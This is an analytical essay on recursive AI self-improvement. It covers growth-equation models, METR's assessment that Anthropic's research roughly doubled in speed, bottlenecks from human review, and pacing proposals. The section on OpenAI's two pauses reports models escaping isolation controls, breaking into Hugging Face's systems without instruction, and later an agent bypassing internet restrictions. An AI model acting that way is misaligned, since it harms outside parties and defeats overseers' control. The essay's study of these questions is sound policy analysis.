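dS/dt = S<sup>1−β</sup> · R<sup>λ</sup>

S is the level of software, meaning how much a lab gets out of a given amount of computing, and dS/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R<sup>λ</sup>/S<sup>β</sup>. If both exponents are 1, a lab whose software is twice as good needs twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

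The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. When λ is 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to S<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is greater than β, so that r exceeds 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, the software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If r is below 1, the software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

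Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. At r = 1.2, β is about 0.83 and each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last, so the tenth takes about two months. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the tenth takes about seven years. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

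| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 283% | About 5,800 years | About 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | About 7 years | About 27 years |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | About 2 months | About 3 years |
| 3.6 | 61% | About 2 days | About 15 months |

Software still improves when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, it becomes four times as efficient in the first 14 months. Forethought similarly argues that automating a feedback loop speeds up progress at first, even if progress later slows again.

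Only r determines whether growth accelerates, but both r and λ affect how sharply it does. If r is 1.2, the tenth doubling takes about two months when λ is 1 and about three and a half months when λ is 0.5.

### Estimates of r, and how far software could go

Forethought takes its estimate of r from Davidson and Houlden (2025), who put it at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The research organisation Epoch reports 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI for a narrower measure that counts only gains in computing efficiency. Forethought concludes that software progress is about as likely as not to accelerate once AI does all the research. This estimate leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so Forethought's overall probability is lower.

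The first and last rows of the table use the two ends of Davidson and Houlden's range. At one end the tenth doubling takes two days, and at the other it takes longer than recorded history. The central estimate of 1.2 is slightly on the side of acceleration, but it isn't a measurement.

The equation has no upper limit. At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about four and a half years. This can't happen, so at some point r must fall or something else must slow the process.

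Forethought estimates that, starting from the first AI that matches the best human experts, software efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, before it reaches physical limits. It assumes that a lab needs 10<sup>29</sup> calculations to train that first AI, while a human learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a gain of five orders of magnitude, and Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that a further seven might be possible. On a fixed stock of chips, the full gain would raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) a trillionfold. If capabilities keep responding to effective compute as they have recently, that would amount to about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

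Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings. If r stayed at 1.2 throughout, they would take about four and a half years, half of it spent on the first six doublings. But r would probably fall as the easier improvements ran out. One scenario Forethought finds fairly plausible is a rapid software explosion that slows after about three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings.

Training time could slow the process sooner. With r at 1.2, the seventh doubling takes three months, about as long as it takes to train a new leading model. Under the equation, software would then double faster than a lab can finish a training run. The lab could make more improvements after training, for example through fine-tuning, which takes much less time. It could also accept shorter runs, since more efficient software needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. It could also start work on one model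 before finishing the last. Schock reports that DeepMind's teams already work on Gemini's successors in parallel. Overlapping the work this way means that each new model is started without help from the model just before it.

These methods reduce the delay but don't remove it. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent speed of progress, which would mean effective training compute doubling every day or so instead of about every three months. It adds that the actual maximum could be lower, for technical or human reasons.

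### What the equation assumes about institutions

The equation relates research effort to better software, with no term for institutional standing. Leaving standing out amounts to assuming that the lab never has to wait for permission, and that the supply of anything it needs from outside either keeps pace as research speeds up or can be replaced by something the lab makes itself. This seems about right for writing code, but less obviously right for data or for tests that need people outside the lab.

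Estimating r from past AI progress also requires assuming that research effort drove that progress. As labs put more effort into research, they also gained money, customers, data and contacts with other scientists, and some of the progress may have come from this wider access. Let A be the amount of this access, and suppose the true equation is dS/dt = S<sup>1−β</sup> · R<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>α</sup>. If A grew in step with R, someone who ignored A would attribute both effects to research and calculate r as (λ + α)/β.

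With invented values of λ = 0.8, α = 0.2 and β = 0.83, the calculated value is 1.2, the same as Forethought's central estimate. If AI then multiplies the research effort while outside access stays the same, the value that matters is λ/β, which is only 0.96, and each doubling takes about 2% longer than the last instead of 11% less time. A defender of the separation claim could reply that α is close to zero for research on algorithms. But because the central estimate is so close to 1, outside access would need to have contributed only a modest amount for holding it fixed to turn acceleration into a gradual slowdown.

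This version of the equation is also fairly favorable to the separation claim, because more research can make up for missing access in it. If an input has no substitute, growth stops when that input runs out, whatever the value of r.

### Whether research can go faster just by adding researchers

Another objection to the equation, which has little to do with institutions, is that it sets no maximum speed for research. A λ below 1 makes each additional researcher less useful, but a lab with enough researchers could still go as fast as it likes. At λ = 0.5, it could go a hundred times faster with 10,000 times the effort. Yet no number of researchers using today's tools could design, train and test a better model in an afternoon.

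Part of the reason is that many computations have to wait for earlier ones. Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but beyond a certain point they don't make any single experiment finish sooner. The lab also can't try everything at once, because a training method with just 100 yes-or-no design choices has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible versions. Researchers therefore have to use the results of one batch of experiments to choose the next.

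According to i-SCOOP's summary, Google DeepMind's report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *From AGI to ASI*, also recognises this limit. Even fully automated researchers would have to run experiments and wait for physical results, which would restrict how fast progress could build on itself. The report leaves open whether recursive improvement would keep accelerating or level off when experiments, hardware or economic inputs failed to keep up.

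The other part of the reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only to the extent that they pursue different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Tools for dividing up research help. Anthropic's agent teams, for example, let a single project make good use of more computing at once. But at any given time, there is a limit to how much research effort a lab can use productively.

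If P is this maximum, the effort that counts is the smaller of R and P. Better software probably raises P too, so we can assume P grows in proportion to S<sup>θ</sup>. If θ is at least 1, P keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers and the earlier results still hold. If θ is between 1/r and 1, growth still accelerates, but less sharply. With r = 1.2, λ = 1 and θ = 0.9, once P is smaller than R, each doubling takes about 95% as long as the last instead of 89%. If θ equals 1/r (about 0.83 here), automation may make progress faster, but progress will not keep accelerating. If θ is below 1/r, progress slows down.

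One reply is that AI systems should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights and background information, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Moving from human to AI researchers could therefore raise P a great deal. But this might happen only once, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could eventually reach the new maximum too. Better memory, or a way for copies to exchange complex ideas directly instead of in words, might raise it again. These changes would improve coordination but would not shorten training runs.

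A lab could also speed up research without adding researchers. Each copy of a model might become better at choosing experiments, and so need fewer to make the same progress. A lab might also keep its AI researchers longer than its human ones, who sometimes leave to start competitors. But copies of a model would share blind spots, which would slow research. A hundred copies of one brilliant physicist might make slower progress than two who disagree.

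Of the two limits on parallel work, the waiting time for an experiment has nothing to do with standing, since it would be the same for an AI that could sign contracts and own property. Coordination is closer to what the skeptics have in mind and to the case of Hutchins's navigation team, but a lab can build that kind of institution for itself.

The size of these effects is unknown, but researchers could study it. They could give increasing numbers of agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time. The NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, would be a good candidate. If a thousand agents got little further in a week than a hundred, P would be low for that kind of work. Researchers could also check which past improvements to the speedrun work independently of the others. People could have found those in parallel, whereas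 improvements that help only in combination probably had to come in sequence.

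## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR researchers worked with staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on how the research cycle runs in practice. Whether it supports the separation claim depends on what METR measured and what else changed at the company during those months.

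### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

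The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method also used in exam design. The analyst estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, on the same scale, by finding the values that best fit all the results. Models therefore don't all have to take the same tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, the analyst plots scores against time, fits two straight lines that meet at a break, and divides the second slope by the first.

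In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, depending mostly on what METR assumed about the spread of task difficulty, and most fitted the data about equally well.

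That assumption matters so much because the scale has no natural unit. Benchmarks can show that one task is harder than another, but the analyst partly decides how much harder. If the hardest tasks are spaced further apart on the scale than in the main analysis, the same new successes count as more progress.

The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 could still be about right for Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change in the trend look more likely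 than a single jump.

METR judged overall that the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks had doubled, though the team was not unanimous and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The judgement also rested on evidence the public can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

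If Anthropic's reason is sound, it is weak evidence against the strong form of the separation claim. Other labs also have chips, code and capable models, but Anthropic thinks they would go faster if they knew what it knows. They are held back partly because that knowledge belongs to another company. They may rediscover it, and AI researchers might do so quickly.

METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A defender of the separation claim would expect this. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether the lab needs little from outside or can pay for what it needs. The second is a serious possibility because Anthropic was then preparing what might be the biggest stock offering ever, as Chan and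 Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. METR also thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

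METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. It had less evidence for separating AI's contribution from other factors. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought the biggest factor was probably hiring, which requires institutional standing. METR nevertheless credited AI with most of the acceleration, but its reasons were redacted, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

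The pace of AI progress has also jumped before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Claude was then writing almost none of Anthropic's code. A new training method can evidently double the pace by itself, so the timing of the second doubling, which came as AI took over more of the work, is not enough to show that AI caused it.

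A further candidate is the computing power that a lab uses for experiments, as distinct from its large training runs. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their extra ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety:

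software progress ∝ (labour)<sup>0.55</sup> · (R&D compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K and the lab also multiplies its R&D compute by K. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of K, but labour supplies only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI therefore accounts for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic could and did expand its R&D compute this much, but a lab short of chips might have managed far less.

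AI can fairly be called a cause of the extra compute too, if the lab wanted the chips only because AI had made them more useful. But this part of AI's effect depends on people at the company deciding to buy chips or take them from other uses, so it doesn't support the separation claim.

The cause of faster progress also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing research rather than more compute or other inputs. In an August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section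 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, since a lab could reach 80% by giving AI its easiest programming and leaving the hard parts to people.

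In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. In a METR trial from the period of its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster. The models in that trial were far weaker, so we can infer little from the slowdown about AI's effect today, but people may still misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

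A fourfold gain would be very large if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one natural meaning, that Anthropic would value its AI as much as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt considered a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. By October, Anthropic's staff were estimating in informal Slack emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

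Tests with a fixed goal show more clearly what the models can do. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world gain, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Comparisons between models are more reliable, and they show very fast improvement at this kind of task, which requires no institutional access.

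In the most striking result, a group of Claude agents carried out a complete research project. Anthropic gave them an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model well when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The goal is to close the gap between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that scored 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%.

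The agents proposed hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings with each other, so within the project they supplied some of the coordination that a human research team would need. But they used 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as many as the two people, and the compute cost about $18,000. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Like the data filter that works only in small experiments, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the 97% overstates how much they contributed to Anthropic's actual models.

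### What eight times more code is worth

Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) noted that METR's staff disagree about how much. Writing for himself rather than for METR, he argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

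In the simplest version of his model, research output is the product of code and all other work, each raised to a power equal to its share of a researcher's time. If coding takes half the time, eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else gives 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8 times the output. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows that this result doesn't depend much on whether code can replace other work, because differences in coding speed and in the value of the extra code almost cancel. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time on coding. To produce eight times as much code, they must then be coding more than eight times as fast, which frees time for the rest of the job. If code can replace other work, they will spend more time on coding, so coding has sped up by less than eight times, but the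 extra code is worth more.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain in research output is 2.1-fold. If half of the remaining code is also of little use, such as code for a polished chart that nobody would have made by hand, the gain drops to about 1.5-fold. METR (2026) tried to separate these effects by surveying people on how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become.

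Even an accurate estimate of how much more researchers get done does not measure how much faster research progresses. By Greenblatt's formula, if researchers get 2.8 times as much done with the same R&D compute, software progress is about 1.8 times as fast. If they get 1.5 times as much done, it is only about 1.25 times as fast. Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with software progress that is 25% faster or 80% faster, and narrowing this down requires a closer look at the code.

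Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate how much AI has sped up researchers' labour. Capability growth comes from both better software and more training compute, so if software alone caused overall progress to double in speed, software must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally to software progress, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra suggests the figure may now be nearer ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. This is much higher than Kwa's estimate for the spring.

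Better models may explain part of the difference. But Cotra also assumes that AI labour caused the acceleration while compute grew no faster than before. If Anthropic increased its R&D compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli suspects, labour would only have had to speed up two to three times at the start, which is close to Kwa's 2.8. The estimates could therefore be quite consistent, but compute would then account for a large share of the acceleration.

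### Work without a clear answer

METR's doubling applies to tasks with clear goals and gradable results. Anthropic has also tried to test judgement, using real sessions where its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It then gave various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

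Anthropic picked these moments because the human had chosen badly, so results on them can't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments where the human's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% figures are accurate, a model would win half of all comparisons only if about two thirds of researchers' decisions were similarly bad. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments, although the judge is from the same family of models and may share their biases.

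METR ran into the same difficulty when it updated its measurements of "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

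Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the models' weakness at it is a gap in the research cycle. This looks more like a lack of ability than a lack of access, since nothing suggests that the models would have designed better evaluations if they could sign contracts. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. If models can learn to judge research only from experts' reactions or from how projects turn out over months, this ability may depend on feedback that the lab can't produce quickly.

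### Telling the explanations apart

Anthropic sped up while Claude had no institutional standing of its own, such as a bank account. That supports the weaker version of the separation claim, that the AI itself needs no standing. METR's uncertainty about the size of the speedup doesn't affect this much, because even if AI raised the pace by only 20% or 30%, it did so without standing.

The past year did not test the stronger claim, that the lab's own outside dealings don't matter either, because those dealings grew along with the share of research that AI did. Anthropic was gaining customers, hiring people and buying computing power throughout. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and that more revenue means more money for compute.

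To see why that is a problem, suppose a lab divides similar research teams into four groups. The first works as teams did before AI, the second gets AI that makes its members 2.8 times as productive, the third gets 2.8 times the R&D compute, and the fourth gets both. The table gives each group's speed of progress, as a multiple of the first group's, under three views of how research works.

| View of research | AI only | More compute only | Both |
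|---|---|---|---|
| Only research labour matters | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Greenblatt's formula | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| The scarcer input sets the pace | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

All three views predict the same speed for the group that gets both, and Anthropic as a whole has been in roughly that position. The second group's speed matters most. If it is nearly as fast as the fourth group, the strong separation claim is right about compute, at least over the length of the experiment. A lab could run the same comparison with new customer data or outside experts' help in place of compute. It would have to keep the teams from using each other's discoveries, and a few months might be too short for any stock of data to run out.

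The equivalent observation for a whole company would be a period in which its computing power, staff and customer base stopped growing while AI took over more of the research. If its models kept improving at the new, faster rate for several generations, outside access would look unimportant. If the rate fell back towards the old one, AI research labour could not have been enough by itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish, among other things, how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate compute. With both series from several labs, outsiders could look for periods when only one rose. They would also need scores on open-ended work, because a lab cut off from the world might keep improving at speeding up code long after it stopped improving at choosing what to study.

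## Permissions that a lab or a government can withhold

Claude could speed up Anthropic's research only because people at Anthropic gave it accounts, computing time and permission to change code, all of which they can withdraw. A lab is itself an institution, with managers, budgets and rules, so an AI has even its current access to chips and code only because somebody chose to grant it. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew such permissions twice, and Anthropic's chief executive asked lawmakers to impose a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

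### From a code change to a new model

An AI agent with an idea for improving a model must first merge its code into the company's shared codebase. Traditionally, another engineer reads the change and can send it back. A refusal does little harm and delays only one idea.

The agent also needs computing time. Managers set quotas on the cluster for each team and project, and scheduling software enforces them. An agent with a quota can keep running small experiments without asking anyone.

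A few senior people probably decide when to start a large training run, perhaps several times a year. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Ideally the documentation would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

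Someone has to approve a trained model for internal deployment before it can help with research on its successor. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Small permissions can take more time in total than large ones because people grant them so often. A ten-minute check on each of a thousand code changes a day would take the full working time of about 20 people, while a week-long review of a large run happens only a few times a year.

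### When review becomes the slowest part

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and s is how many times as fast that part now runs. Suppose human review takes 20% of the research cycle and AI makes the other 80% run ten times as fast. The cycle then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the other 80% took no time, the cycle would run only 5 times as fast.

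Review now takes up about 71% of the shortened cycle, which gives the lab a strong reason to cut it. Making everything else another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Halving the review time would raise it to 5.6, and a manager could do that in an afternoon by telling staff to check less. That reason is stronger if AI writes longer code than people do, since giving reviewers 50% more to read would lower the speed-up to about 2.6.

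Amdahl's law assumes that the other work waits for the review. A lab can avoid some of the waiting by letting agents start new projects while people read the results of the previous ones. But if the agents keep writing faster than people can read, the unread changes pile up.

Anthropic reported that as employees pushed more code, human code review became "a new bottleneck". Staff working with Claude also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

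A lab can respond by giving the review to AI as well. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic estimates that if this reviewer had read every earlier change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. People had missed all of those bugs, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer but a weaker reason to drop the human one, because the estimate doesn't measure how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss. If a lab dropped human review anyway, the ceiling of 5 in the example would disappear.

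### Two pauses at OpenAI

In 2026, while OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

OpenAI responded by immediately stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra,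 an unreleased model.

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how long the delays were. It did report that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it checks. At that rate, a fixed set of chips can do only about 83% as much of that activity as before.

Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the upgrades were insufficient. An agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. OpenAI says this second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

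The two pauses add up to about 25 days. If all progress had stopped on those days, OpenAI would have lost about 7% of a year's work. The actual loss was probably smaller, since researchers could still plan experiments, write code and use older models. But if an intelligence explosion made progress a hundred times faster, which is about the maximum Forethought considers possible, 25 days would bring as much progress as almost seven years at the recent pace. Withholding permission therefore slows AI more, and sets the lab back further, as research speeds up.

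OpenAI's delays are evidence against the strongest form of the separation claim, because people slowed research by taking away access that the models already had. But the delays are not evidence that legal standing matters, since a model with its own bank account would also have had to stop.

### Training without the internet

Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that OpenAI said in October it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. This bears more directly on the separation claim than a pause does, because a pause stops the research itself, whereas the internet rule removes only the model's contact with the outside world. The model keeps its code, chips and stored data, and can still practise on tasks that run inside the lab. If the separation claim is right, OpenAI's models should keep improving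 at about the same speed.

OpenAI has not said whether they have. The "great cost and delays" of August came before the rule and had other causes, including moving research jobs to more secure systems. By early December the rule was only about six weeks old, half the time it takes to train a large model.

Comparing different skills would help test the separation claim. If the claim is right, limits on access should hardly slow progress in programming and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers offline, though skill at using live websites might improve more slowly. If programming also fell behind its earlier trend, with the same chips and staff, outside contact would seem to contribute more to general ability than the claim's defenders suppose.

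Even a clear result from the rule would show only whether a model needs to act on the outside world during training, not whether a lab could do without the outside world. OpenAI can save copies of web pages before a run starts and let the model search those, and the company itself still buys data, serves customers and learns from them.

### A waiting period between models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a delay before internal deployment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that developers need to slow down, though he rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

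The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, and Amodei said this could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

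A wait slows research proportionally more when research is already fast. Assume for now that all research stops during a wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range. If a generation of models takes 180 days without the wait, it takes 255 days with it, or 1.4 times as long. If AI has cut a generation to 30 days, the wait extends it to 105 days, or 3.5 times as long. However fast research became, the lab could not complete more than about five generations a year.

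In practice, research would continue with the previous model during the wait. Suppose each new model does research twice as fast as the last, but the problems also become twice as hard, so that without a wait every generation would take 180 days. During the 75-day wait, the older model does half the work that the new one would have done. The generation then takes about 218 days instead of 255. The wait adds even less time if each model is only slightly better than the one before.

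| Generation without a wait | Research stops during the wait | Research continues, each model twice as fast as the last | Research continues, each model 25% faster than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 255 days (1.4 times as long) | 218 days (1.2 times) | 195 days (1.1 times) |
| 30 days | 105 days (3.5 times) | 65 days (2.2 times) | 44 days (1.5 times) |

In the last two figures of the bottom row, the lab finishes each model before it is allowed to use the previous one, so it always works with a model at least one generation out of date.

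Gould and Bostock tested Amodei's proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest model of an intelligence explosion. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. In an earlier essay, Amodei had described the benefits if pacing gained "even an extra year or two". By these figures, his waiting period would gain much less.

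The result would probably be different if models improved in larger jumps, since the model in use would be further behind. But a wait that applies only to a "much stronger" model gives labs a reason to avoid large jumps, because a lab could adopt a series of models, each only a little better than the last, and never have to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the one the lab was using 75 days earlier.

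A wait also slows an explosion proportionally more in its later stages. In the growth equation with r = 1.2, λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling of software efficiency takes about two months and the fortieth about two days. If every improvement reaches the AI researchers 75 days late, the tenth takes a little over three months and the fortieth about three weeks. Growth still accelerates, but much less sharply towards the end.

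Another objection is that no fixed number of days suits every model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing should mean giving labs "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Seventy-five days might be far too short for a model that behaves strangely in tests and longer than necessary for one that doesn't. But a regulator can check more easily whether a fixed period has passed than whether a lab has taken enough time.

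The proposal also has little political support so far. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says it met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act when technology executives called for regulation in September. That month David Sacks, a senior Trump adviser on AI, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that concern about the technology was becoming "a panic".

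### What California and the EU already require

Governments can restrict what a lab gets from outside, for example through export controls on chips or building permits for data centres. They have done much less to restrict what a lab does with a model it has already trained. California and the European Union both regulate the largest AI developers, but neither generally requires them to get approval before using a new model internally.

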